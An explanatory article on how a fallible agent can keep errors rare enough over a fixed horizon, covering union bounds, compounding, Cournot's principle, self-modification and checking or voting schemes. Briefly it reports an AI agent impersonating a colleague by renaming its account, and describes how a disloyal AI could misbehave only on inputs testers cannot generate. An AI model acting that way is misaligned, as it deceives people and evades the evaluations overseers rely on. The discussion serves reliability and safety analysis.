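# Effective perfection: whether a fallible agent can make its errors rare enough to act as if flawless

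## What it means for a fallible agent to act as if flawless

An agent is effectively perfect if its chance of making even one error, over all the acts in question, is below a stated small number. Any one of its acts could still go wrong, but over the whole set its behaviour will almost certainly match that of an infallible agent. "Effective perfection" is not an established technical term. The ideas behind it come from probability theory, fault-tolerant computing, reliability engineering, physics and epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge), and people who build AI agents have recently run into the same problem.

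An agent can be effectively perfect only over a given number of acts, and one that is effectively perfect over a thousand may not be over a million. Suppose an agent has the same nonzero chance of erring on each act, however small, and its errors are independent. The chance that it completes n acts without an error shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an agent that acts forever will almost surely err. But for any number of acts fixed in advance, even a billion, the chance of at least one error can be as close to zero as we like if the chance per act is small enough.

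In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) treated error as "an essential part of the process" and gave it the same weight in a machine's design as the intended logic. He considered a memory circuit that should keep emitting pulses once it has been switched on. If the circuit errs in 1% of cycles, the chance that it is in the right state falls to about 57% after 100 cycles and is barely above 50% after 300. By then its output is practically unrelated to its input. Von Neumann asked whether a machine built from parts that fail at a given rate could keep the chance of error in its final output below a number chosen in advance. He found that redundancy could achieve this if the parts were reliable enough.

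### The terms

Every known agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, energy, memory, computing power and knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* surveys the work of the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who showed that even a small set of beliefs can be too large to test for consistency by brute force. Someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs would have to check 2 to the power 140 combinations of true and false, a number with 43 digits. This would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

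An act is a unit of behaviour that counts as right or wrong under the agent's specification, such as a chess move or a line in a ledger. An error is an act that departs from what the specification requires in that situation. The horizon, n, is the number of acts over which the agent must not err. The final error rate, e, is the chance that an act is wrong after any checks the agent applies. The error budget, d, is the largest acceptable chance of at least one error over the horizon. An agent is effectively perfect when its chance of erring at least once in n acts is below d.

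The number of acts in a run depends on which acts are counted and on whether the agent fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied failed runs of agents built on large language models (AI systems trained on text, which here choose tools and act over many steps). In one run, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and these two did the damage. Failure can also increase the count, as when repeated attempts turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. It seems safest to set n from the specification before the agent starts, and to state e for the same unit.

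### Execution, choice and specification

Effective perfection concerns execution, meaning whether the agent does what its specification requires. An agent can do this flawlessly and still pass over a better act, and the specification itself may be one that nobody should have given it.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) draws the standard contrast between two ideals for choosing actions, perfect rationality and bounded optimality. A perfectly rational agent follows the rule with the highest expected value among all possible rules for turning what it has perceived so far into its next action. This definition does not account for the limits of the machine that has to follow the rule. A real machine usually cannot finish working out an action before the next thing happens. A chess program that searches every line to the end would pick the right move, but it might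 take 10^50 times too long, and under tournament rules it would lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program with the highest expected value among all the programs its own hardware can run. Some program always meets that standard, whereas in most environments of interest no real machine can be perfectly rational.

In one worked example, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the agent knows that it has 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs the 5-second procedure, even though the 7-second one has a higher expected reward. This is not an error if the specification asks for the best procedure that fits the deadline.

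Bounded optimality does not make errors rare, though. The automatic mail sorter that Russell and Subramanian also discuss could be bounded-optimal and still put letters in the wrong bin every day, if no program that fits the machine does better. A pocket calculator, on the other hand, may never give a wrong sum, even though it makes no choices. How interesting a claim of effective perfection is depends on the specification. Effective perfection is easy when the specification requires little, and an agent instructed only to do nothing achieves it immediately. It is impossible when the specification requires an act that no program can produce in time, such as Cherniak's consistency test, because then every act is an error and no amount of checking helps.

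An agent that meets its specification can still do the wrong thing, because the specification itself may be wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says a service failure occurs either when a system breaks its specification or when the specification describes the system's function badly. (What the paper calls a "failure" to meet the specification is an error here. The paper uses "error" for a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure.) Making errors rarer reduces only the first kind of failure, and an agent with a bad specification will then carry out the wrong instructions more consistently.

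A subtler version of the problem appears when an agent learns. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether future AI systems could keep the same goals for millions of years. They think digital error correction can protect stored data and the running of programs almost completely. But error correction does not prevent changes that result from processing new data correctly. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb, and if its goals are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, this learning may shift them even when every computation is correct. Comparing redundant copies would not reveal the shift, since copies given the same data would all change in the same way. Similarly, a payments program instructed to update its list of trusted suppliers from incoming letters can process a forged letter without error and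 then pay the forger.

### Two formulas

Probability theory gives two ways to calculate the chance of an error over the whole horizon from the chance of an error per act, based on different assumptions.

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, needs almost nothing:

chance of at least one error ≤ n × e

Over a very large number of runs, each n acts long with an error rate of e per act, the average number of errors per run is n × e. Every run that contains an error adds at least one to the total, so the share of runs with an error cannot exceed n × e. This limit holds whether or not the errors are connected. If the acts have different error rates, the limit is the sum of their rates.

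The same bound appears in epistemology. In a 1975 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Adams and Levine define a statement's uncertainty as the chance that it is false, and state that the uncertainty of a valid conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. For example, in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the premise "this ticket will lose" is 99% certain for each ticket, but the 100 premises together validly imply that no ticket wins, which is certainly false.

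The compounding formula gives an exact figure, but only if the errors are independent. The chance that one act is right is 1 − e. For independent acts the chances multiply, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − e)^n, and therefore:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Final error rate (e) | Horizon (n) | Union bound (n × e) | Chance of an error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 acts | 100% | 63.4% |
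| 1 in a million | 1 million acts | 100% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million acts | 1% | just under 1% |

Even an agent with an error rate of one in a million is more likely than not to err at least once in a million acts. In the first two rows, the union bound is useless because it only limits the chance of error to at most 100%. In the third row, the two formulas nearly agree. They always do when n × e is small, because runs with two or more errors are then so rare that counting them more than once hardly matters. Effective perfection requires a small n × e, so the union bound loses almost no accuracy there. To have a 99% chance of no error in a million acts, the agent needs an error rate of about one in 100 million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes AI agents that completed a task of this length without an error.

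*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the compounding formula for the number of acts an agent can perform with a given chance of success. In the present symbols, that number is ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − e). With an error rate of 1%, the chance of a run without errors drops below one half at 69 acts. With a rate of 0.1%, it does so at 693. But if the budget and the error rate are both 1%, the agent can perform only one act.

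### When errors depend on one another

Two errors are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. For a given error rate, the share of runs that contain an error depends on how the errors are related. An agent that errs on 1% of its acts, in runs of 100 acts, is an example. If its errors are independent, 63% of runs contain at least one. If its errors all occur together, so that one run in a hundred is wrong from beginning to end and the others have no errors, 1% of runs contain an error. If every run contains exactly one error, the share is 100%.

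Arguments about AI often skip this step. One well-known argument predicts much worse long outputs than real language models produce. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. According to the argument, a model with a 1% error rate per token (a word or piece of a word) will get a 100-token text entirely right only 37% of the time, so long outputs are doomed. The paper explains the models' better performance by saying that tokens are unequal, and that the coherence of the whole text depends on a small share of key tokens. But unequal error rates cannot be the full explanation. Two independent acts with error rates of 1% each both succeed 98.01% of the time, while with rates of 0% and 2% they both succeed 98% of the time, which is slightly worse. Long texts can stay coherent because a slip on a minor token often does no harm, and later tokens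 can repair an earlier one. Most of those slips were never errors by any sensible specification, so the true n is far below the number of tokens.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate is constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but by turn 15 the best model answering without written-out reasoning had made a mistake in more than half its runs. They then planted errors in the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

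Errors that make later errors more likely don't change the chance of a flawless run, because only the first error counts. Wang and colleagues write that chance as the product, over all acts, of 1 minus the probability that an act fails given that no earlier act has failed. This formula holds whether or not errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no mistakes, and this decline does lower the chance of a flawless run. Anyone who measured the error rate e on the first few acts and multiplied it by the number of acts n would have been too optimistic. The union bound would not have prevented this mistake, because it allows for dependence between errors but still requires the correct error rate.

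*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding of errors is a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and that real runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong. Errors in computer hardware aren't always independent either. In an example from Finnveden and colleagues, a meteor that hits a computer damages all the bits at once.

### Typical situations and every situation

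An agent's error rate also depends on how its situations are chosen. Suppose an agent can meet a million different situations and always gets the same one wrong and the rest right. If each act's situation is drawn at random, with all equally likely, its error rate is one in a million, and it has a 63% chance of erring at least once in a million acts, as in the table. But an opponent who knows which situation it gets wrong can make it err on the first act.

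Most published error rates are averages of this sort. Avižienis and colleagues want designers to state the acceptable frequency of failures for "a given use environment", and Russell and Subramanian weight an agent's value in each possible environment by how likely that environment is. Averaging is reasonable for a mail sorter, because nobody is choosing letters to make it fail. It is much less reasonable where someone gains from the agent's mistakes, or where the agent itself might choose when to fail. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some inputs are hard for a tester to generate but easy for the tested system to recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. A disloyal AI system could behave badly only on those inputs and still have an excellent measured error rate.

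Von Neumann did his calculations on the simple assumption that each basic part malfunctions with the same chance, independently of everything else. But he described another assumption as a good deal more realistic, that malfunctions may depend on each other and on the state of the whole machine, as long as the chance of one never exceeds a fixed limit in any state. For an agent's acts, the equivalent assumption is that the chance of an error on the next act is at most e, whatever has happened so far and whatever situation comes next. The chance of a clean run of n acts is then at least (1 − e)^n, so the chance of any error over the run is at most 1 − (1 − e)^n. The compounding formula therefore gives an upper bound without assuming independence, and the bound holds even if an opponent chooses every situation after watching all the previous acts. Someone still has to establish the limit for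 every state the agent can reach, including those that no test has ever produced.

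## How rare an error must be

The acceptable error rate for a single act follows from the horizon and the error budget. By the union bound, an agent stays within its budget if the error rates of all its acts add up to no more than d. The simplest way to ensure this is to give every act an equal share:

e = d / n

With a budget of 1% and a horizon of a million acts, this gives one in 100 million, as before. An agent that takes on ten times as much work must make its errors ten times rarer to stay as safe.

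The shares do not have to be equal. Suppose that 1,000 of the million acts are irreversible payments. With equal shares, the chance that any payment is wrong is at most one in 100,000. To lower that limit to one in a million, the owner needs an error rate of one in a billion for each payment, but can leave the other 999,000 acts at about one in 100 million. One natural rule is to set each act's error rate in inverse proportion to the damage an error would do. Every act then has the same expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its chance.

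### Standards in aviation and cryptography

American and European guidance for large aircraft allows each type of catastrophic system failure about once in a billion flight hours. This limit, aviation's best-known safety figure, comes from dividing a risk budget in this way. Regulators started from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's systems. They set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all systems together, assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and gave each an equal share.

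The failure rate allowed for the whole aircraft is therefore a hundred times the famous figure. A fleet that flew 100 million hours and only just met the standard would have about ten catastrophic system failures. Any one passenger would be very safe, but the fleet would not be effectively perfect over those hours.

Cryptographers tie the acceptable chance of a break-in to a security parameter, s, such as the length of a key in bits. They call a function of s negligible if, for every power c, it is smaller than 1/s^c once s is large enough. For example, 2^-s is negligible, but 1/s^10 is not, because an attacker who made s^10 attempts would have a good chance of succeeding. The definition accounts for any horizon, meaning the attacker's number of attempts, that grows no faster than some power of s, because a negligible function multiplied by such a power is still negligible.

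The definition of "negligible" describes only what happens as the key length s grows. An attacker's chance of success could be 1 up to s = 1,000 and 2^-s afterwards and still count as negligible, though the attacker would always break a 128-bit key. The user has to calculate the actual error rate for a chosen key length. If guessing is the only possible attack on a 128-bit key, a billion billion guesses have about a 3 in 10^21 chance of finding it.

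### Cournot's principle

The French mathematician Émile Borel instead proposed fixed thresholds below which a probability is negligible: one in a million (10^-6) on the human scale, 10^-15 on the scale of the Earth, and 10^-50 on the scale of the cosmos. The Earth threshold is the human threshold divided by a billion, which is roughly what equal shares would give if the horizon were everyone alive in Borel's time.

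These thresholds put a number on the "very small" in Cournot's principle, which is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. The statistician Glenn Shafer gives one traditional wording: "An event with very small probability will not happen." *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713. In 1843, Cournot seems to have been the first to write explicitly that all the predictive power of classical probability comes from this principle. For example, we can calculate that a coin will almost certainly land heads between 4,900 and 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses, but we learn nothing about real coins from this unless we are willing to act on the "almost certainly".

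Cournot's own principle may have been stricter than the one later writers named after him. Martin argues in *La valeur objective du calcul des probabilités selon Cournot* that the two differ and that Cournot's concerned physical impossibility. Cournot called an event physically impossible if its probability was infinitely small. Such a probability stays infinitely small over any finite number of acts, whereas a one-in-a-million chance of error per act can add up to a large one.

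The principle applies only to an event specified in advance. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10^-68, far below even Borel's cosmic threshold, yet every shuffle produces some order. For an agent, the event to specify is "at least one error in these n acts". If its probability is below the threshold, we can expect no errors. We can't apply the principle to each act separately, because small chances add up, as in the lottery example. The threshold therefore applies to the budget d, and the rate e must be n times smaller.

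### Whether a small probability may be ignored

An agent can meet a very small error budget without anyone treating the remaining chance of error as zero. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat it as zero when deciding what to do.

The standard rule in decision theory is to maximise expected utility. For each act, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. Under this rule, a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can outweigh everything else. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks someone for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to give them a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. A person who maximises expected utility and whose utilities have no upper limit should pay if the promise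 is big enough.

Monton (2019) concludes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake, because otherwise in some situations they will, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) makes a weaker claim in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, that rationality does not require decision makers to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability, though it allows them to.

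Proposed cutoffs differ enormously. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, which he thought nobody worried about. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and thinks that, within reason, the threshold can vary from person to person. The table treats each cutoff as an error rate per act and shows how many acts an agent could perform before the union bound on its chance of making any error reached 1%.

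| Cutoff | Probability | Acts within a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 1,447 |
| Borel, human scale | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| Borel, terrestrial scale | 1 in 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| Monton | 1 in 2 × 10^15 | 20 trillion |
| Borel, cosmic scale | 1 in 10^50 | 10^48 |

Even a generous cutoff is only as reliable as the calculated probability it is applied to. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates low objective chances from low credences (degrees of belief) that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. An engineer might calculate that a machine has a 10^-15 chance of failing and still have a 1% doubt about the assumptions. The calculated chance may be negligible on the scale of the Earth, but the 1% doubt isn't on any of these scales.

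#### Losses without a limit

Suppose that an agent's owner accepts an expected loss of at most c per act. If the worst error would cause a loss of L, an error rate of c / L is low enough. But if losses have no upper limit, no positive rate is low enough, because for any such rate, some possible loss is greater than c divided by it. At Monton's cutoff of one in 2 quadrillion, an error that took 2 quintillion lives would mean an expected loss of a thousand lives. With a lower cutoff, a larger disaster would give the same expected loss.

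One response is to limit how bad an outcome can count as being. This makes a fixed error rate defensible again, but Kosonen describes an unpleasant consequence. If many unhappy lives already bring the total close to the limit, adding a vast number more hardly changes it, so an equal chance of giving one more person a lollipop could make up for them.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the two sides of this problem recklessness and timidity, and define versions of both for bad payoffs as well as good ones. Roughly, a reckless view lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate decisions, while a timid one refuses some very good trades between probability and payoff. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that refusing to chase tiny chances of enormous value also has severe drawbacks. One is that the ranking of two options can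 depend on remote events that neither affects, including events in ancient Egypt.

Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive and finds that every approach has some implausible implication. But many practical agents can avoid the problem. A payments program that cannot spend more than the account holds has a known worst loss, at least in money, and its owner can use that to set an acceptable error rate. The problem remains for an agent whose mistakes could do harm of unknown size.

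#### One risk split into many

A cutoff for single acts has another weakness, even when losses are limited. Suppose an agent ignores every risk below one in a million and performs 10 million acts, each with an independent one-in-10-million chance of disaster. It ignores the risk every time, but it has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

In one of Kosonen's examples, somebody fires into the air in a crowded area during a celebration. Each person nearby enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit someone. If each person's risk counts as zero, firing is better for each of them. In another, many operators of defence systems could each try to stop an asteroid, at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. If they all ignore that chance, nobody tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth, although together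 they could almost certainly have stopped it.

The same thing can happen within a single decision, because people can describe outcomes in more or less detail. "The program pays the wrong amount" may have a chance of one in 1,000, while each exact wrong amount has a chance of less than one in a million. Anyone who ignored each exact amount because it was so unlikely would ignore the whole risk. Kosonen suggests treating outcomes of equal value as the same outcome, which would help here if all wrong payments were equally bad.

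Some versions of the cutoff also violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every case and better in some possible case. They rank a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize no higher than no ticket. Kosonen cites Yoaav Isaacs, among others, on this objection. Using small probabilities to break ties solves the simplest case but not more complicated ones. Mixing several gambles into one can also push all their probabilities below the cutoff. Someone can exploit this with a series of trades (a "money pump") that leaves a person who uses the cutoff paying for something they could have had for free.

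Effective perfection is defined by the chance of an error, and the firing example shows how that chance can build up when every part of it looks negligible. Not everyone agrees that risks add up in the same way. On the normic theory, an event's risk depends on how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen, so a thousand equally abnormal mishaps may be no riskier together than one. Martin Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, argues that a reinterpretation of the theory can partly answer critics who say that risks do add up. The theory may be a reasonable account of how people use the word "risk", but effective perfection doesn't depend on that usage.

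The natural remedy is to apply the cutoff to the whole run, but someone then has to decide what belongs to the run. If a company operates a million copies of an agent, each with a one in 1,000 chance of erring over its own horizon, it should expect about a thousand of them to err. Each copy may stay within its own error budget while the company far exceeds any reasonable one. Kosonen notes that counting other people's choices also has a drawback, since what one asteroid operator ought to do then depends on how many others exist, even if they are far away and act independently. This seems acceptable for an error budget, because whoever sets the budget has to say whose acts it covers anyway.

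### When the agent never stops

In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) calls the long run the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, and says everyone should assign a non-negligible probability to living forever. He suggests trimming extreme, improbable values instead of deleting their probabilities, and thinks this can answer the objection.

An agent that acts for ever can lower its error rate from one act to the next so that all the rates add up to a finite total. The union bound then limits its chance of ever erring to that total. For example, rates of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to about 1.1%, so an agent with these rates has almost a 99% chance of never making an error. Equal shares do not work here, because d / n shrinks to zero as n grows without limit, and any constant error rate above zero makes an error almost certain eventually.

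If errors are independent, an agent has a chance of never making one only if its error rate falls fast enough. Suppose the rate is 1/2 on the first act, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of n acts without an error is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(n + 1) and shrinks towards zero. If the rates are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that chance never falls below one half. The first set of rates has an infinite sum, while the second adds up to about 0.64. In general, an error is almost certain to happen eventually if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single act is certain to fail, the agent has some chance of avoiding errors for ever.

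An agent could keep to a budget of d forever by allowing act number i an error rate of d / (i × (i + 1)), because these rates add up to d. With a budget of 1%, the first act may have an error rate of 0.5%, the thousandth about one in 100 million, and the millionth about one in 100 trillion.

Participants in an online discussion of "Tiling Agents", a paper about AI systems that rewrite themselves and need to trust their rewritten versions, discussed whether error rates would fall like this. One described the aim as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure. Another replied that the chance at each stage need not be infinitesimal, and gave the series 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, which totals less than 2%. The next person to reply asked why the chances would fall if the failures were statistically independent. This person allowed that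 they might, if the modifications were far apart in time and humanity or lesser AI systems solved many problems for the self-modifier, but found both the outside help and the time-frame implausible, and thought it absurd that anyone could know them well enough to assign such probabilities. In another comment, a participant compared AI to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly reliably, and predicted that an AI system's goals would become more stable in a similar way.

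The arithmetic of the series is right, but the objection seems stronger than the analogy. The series requires the billionth modification to have a failure chance with a billion zeros after the decimal point, and economic growth doesn't suggest a way to achieve that. The gentler shares above would require a chance of about 10^-20 for that modification, given a budget of 1%. An agent might reach such rates without outside help by checking each modification more thoroughly than the last, but only if more checking keeps reducing the error rate. If some constant rate remains however much the agent checks, the sum is infinite again.

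The participant who described the aim had a different approach in mind, in which the agent proves from fixed axioms that each modification is safe. The main doubt is then whether the axioms are true, and that doubt counts once instead of separately for each of a billion modifications.

### Errors that change the agent

Self-modification also makes the number of errors a poor guide to the harm they do. Over a million acts, an agent with an error rate of one in a million will spoil one act on average if each error affects only a single act. But if the first error damages the agent so that every later act is wrong too, the agent will spoil about 368,000 acts on average. The chance of making no errors is about 37% in both cases, so the union bound does not distinguish between them.

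*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies a related problem, in which an agent can choose a worse version of itself. At each step, the agent picks an action and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) it will follow at the next step. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per step, so with γ = 0.99 a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. The highest discounted total it can expect is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case.

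The agent is slightly imperfect. At the start, its expected discounted value is within a small amount, ε (epsilon), of the best possible. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues had shown that self-modification does no harm if ε is zero. Tětek and colleagues prove that otherwise the expected loss of future value at step t, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as about

ε / γ^(t−1)

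until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The loss can therefore grow exponentially until the agent's future is worthless by its original standards.

The proof uses the fact that, seen from the first step, a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) of its size. The starting condition requires this discounted loss to be at most ε, so the loss itself can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1). To show that losses can get this large, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that adopts a new policy at every step. Its policies choose an action worth 1 until a certain step, and an action worth 0 from then on. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can act perfectly for 917 steps and then choose the worthless action forever. Making ε a hundred times smaller delays the switch by only about 458 steps.

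Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the option they judge best but have slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. These agents lose value too, but the possible loss does not grow with time, because they never choose a modification that looks worse to them. For example, an agent whose values are off by at most ε per step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

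The theorem describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will decay. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, that rewriting has no direct effect on the world and plays no part in the agent's values or beliefs, and that no human operator can correct the agent. They limit the size of the agent's imperfection but do not model how often large and small errors occur. An operator who could restore the original policy every 100 steps would prevent the collapse in the example above.

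The result also depends on discounting. If the agent cares about the distant future only as much as its discount factor implies, it has lost no more than ε by its own measure. This is a problem when people want it to perform well for a long time and have added discounting only to make its calculations manageable. Over a fixed horizon with no discounting, the same proof limits the expected loss at every step to ε, because a late loss counts as much as an early one. An error budget likewise counts an error on the last act as much as one on the first. If the agent can modify itself, the budget must also cover every act of its successors.

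## Driving the error rate down by repeated checks

An agent with a raw error rate (p) of 1% that must perform a million acts on an error budget of 1% needs to make its errors a million times rarer. It can do this without becoming more skilful, by checking each act several times before carrying it out. Each check multiplies the error rate by a fraction, so a few mediocre checks can make errors extremely rare. For now, this assumes that the checks fail independently of one another and that the machinery combining their results always works.

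### Successive checks

The agent drafts an act, puts it through k checks in turn, and carries it out only if it passes them all. If any check rejects the act, the agent starts again with a new draft. A wrong act gets through a single check with a chance equal to the miss rate, q, so it gets through all k with chance q^k. The final error rate is therefore about:

e ≈ p × q^k

To stay within its budget over n acts, the agent needs n × p × q^k to be no more than d. Solving for k gives

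k = ln(np/d) / ln(1/q)

rounded up to a whole number. With p = 1%, q = 10% and d = 1%, a million acts need 6 checks each, and a million million acts need 12. The second horizon is a million times longer but only doubles the checks per act, because every extra check lets the agent perform ten times as many acts. A check with a miss rate of 1% does the work of two with a miss rate of 10%. Making the agent itself ten times more accurate saves only one of the six checks.

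The formula p × q^k slightly underestimates the final error rate. Because the agent replaces rejected drafts, the final error rate is the share of accepted acts that are wrong, which here is about 1% higher than the formula gives. With six checks, the union bound over a million acts is 1.01%, so a strict owner would add a seventh.

False alarms make a bigger difference. If each check also rejects 5% of right acts, it multiplies the odds that an accepted act is wrong by 0.10/0.95, where 0.95 is the chance that a right act passes. Six checks now leave a 1.4% chance of an error over the million acts, so the agent needs seven. A right act passes all seven only 70% of the time, so the agent has to draft each act about 1.45 times on average. In the worst case, a check lets through 10% of wrong acts and 10% of right ones. Six such checks would reject all but one draft in a million and leave the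 error rate at 1%.

An agent with a deadline may also run out of attempts. In the example with seven checks, it needs time for 16 attempts per act to keep the chance of this below one in 100 million. This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing. If one check always rejects payments to a supplier with an unusual name, a correct payment to that supplier will never go through, even if the other six checks pass it. A check that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, but it also blocks every correct act. Where the specification requires an act by a certain time, failing to act is also an error and counts toward the same error budget.

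### Majority voting

Requiring every check to agree before acting makes wrong acts rare, but it also blocks some right ones. Majority voting treats wrongly acting and wrongly holding back alike. Suppose an act depends on a yes-or-no question. The agent answers the question k times independently, with probability p of being wrong each time, and acts on the majority answer (an odd k avoids ties).

If k independent votes are each right 90% of the time, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 0.6^k. The proof uses a score that starts at 1, triples with every wrong vote, and is divided by 3 with every right vote. If most votes are wrong, the score ends above 1. Each vote multiplies the score by 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 / 3 = 0.6 on average, and since the votes are independent, the average final score is 0.6^k. Because the score is never negative, the share of runs in which it reaches 1 can't exceed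 that average. 37 votes are enough to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in 100 million.

This is a case of the Chernoff bound. For other error rates below one half, the best multiplier is the square root of (1 − p)/p, and the bound becomes:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(k/2)

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit that is easier to work with. Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(½ − p)², and 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), the Chernoff bound implies:

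chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2k(½ − p)²)

A total of ln(1/e) / (2(½ − p)²) votes is therefore enough to reach a final error rate of e. For one error in 100 million, the formula gives about 920 votes if each is right 60% of the time, and 58 if each is right 90% of the time. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin over one half, so it rises to about 92,000 if each vote is right only 51% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent votes of unequal quality, with p as their average error rate.

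If each vote on a yes-or-no question is right less than half the time, say 40%, the majority is wrong more often as the number of votes grows. At exactly 50%, extra votes change nothing. A high average accuracy can hide this problem. An agent's votes might be right 90% of the time overall, but on one act in a thousand they might be right only 40% of the time, and with enough votes the agent would get nearly all of those acts wrong.

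When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if most votes are wrong, because the wrong votes may be scattered. If the right answer gets 40% of votes on average and no other answer gets more than 10%, the right answer will almost certainly have the most votes in a large enough sample. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* informally requires that the right answer be likely to come up and that no wrong answer be more likely.

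### Voting until one answer leads

An agent can use fewer votes by collecting them only until one answer is k votes ahead, rather than fixing the number in advance. This rule has been used with AI agents. The process is the same as in the gambler's ruin problem, which Pascal and Fermat discussed in the 1650s. Two players start with k coins each, the loser of each round gives the winner a coin, and the game ends when one player has none left.

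The error rate follows from pairing up sequences of votes. Take any sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and turn every wrong vote into a right one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the right answer k votes ahead. The original has k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times that of its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the ratio of wrong verdicts to right ones. The final error rate is therefore:

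e = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 90% of the time, the odds of a wrong verdict with a lead of k votes are 1 to 9^k, so a lead of 9 votes brings the error rate below one in 100 million.

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by 1 − 2p on average, and voting almost always ends when that lead reaches k, so the average number of votes is about k/(1 − 2p). For a lead of 9, this is just over 11. The table compares the methods for a final error rate of one in 100 million.

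| Votes needed | Each vote right 60% of the time | Each vote right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, by Hoeffding's inequality | about 920 | 58 |
| Fixed number, by the Chernoff bound | about 900 | 37 |
| Fixed number, calculated exactly | about 770 | 31 |
| Average number when stopping at a sufficient lead | 230 (lead of 46) | 11 (lead of 9) |

Part of the reduction in votes comes from stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. An agent that planned for 31 votes could stop as soon as 16 agreed, which would take about 18 votes on average. The rest comes from using votes where they are most useful. At 90% accuracy, about 39% of acts finish after nine votes, all of them right, and only close contests continue for long. The rule is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding between two hypotheses as evidence arrives. *Solving a Million-Step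 LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives the test's optimality as the reason for choosing the rule.

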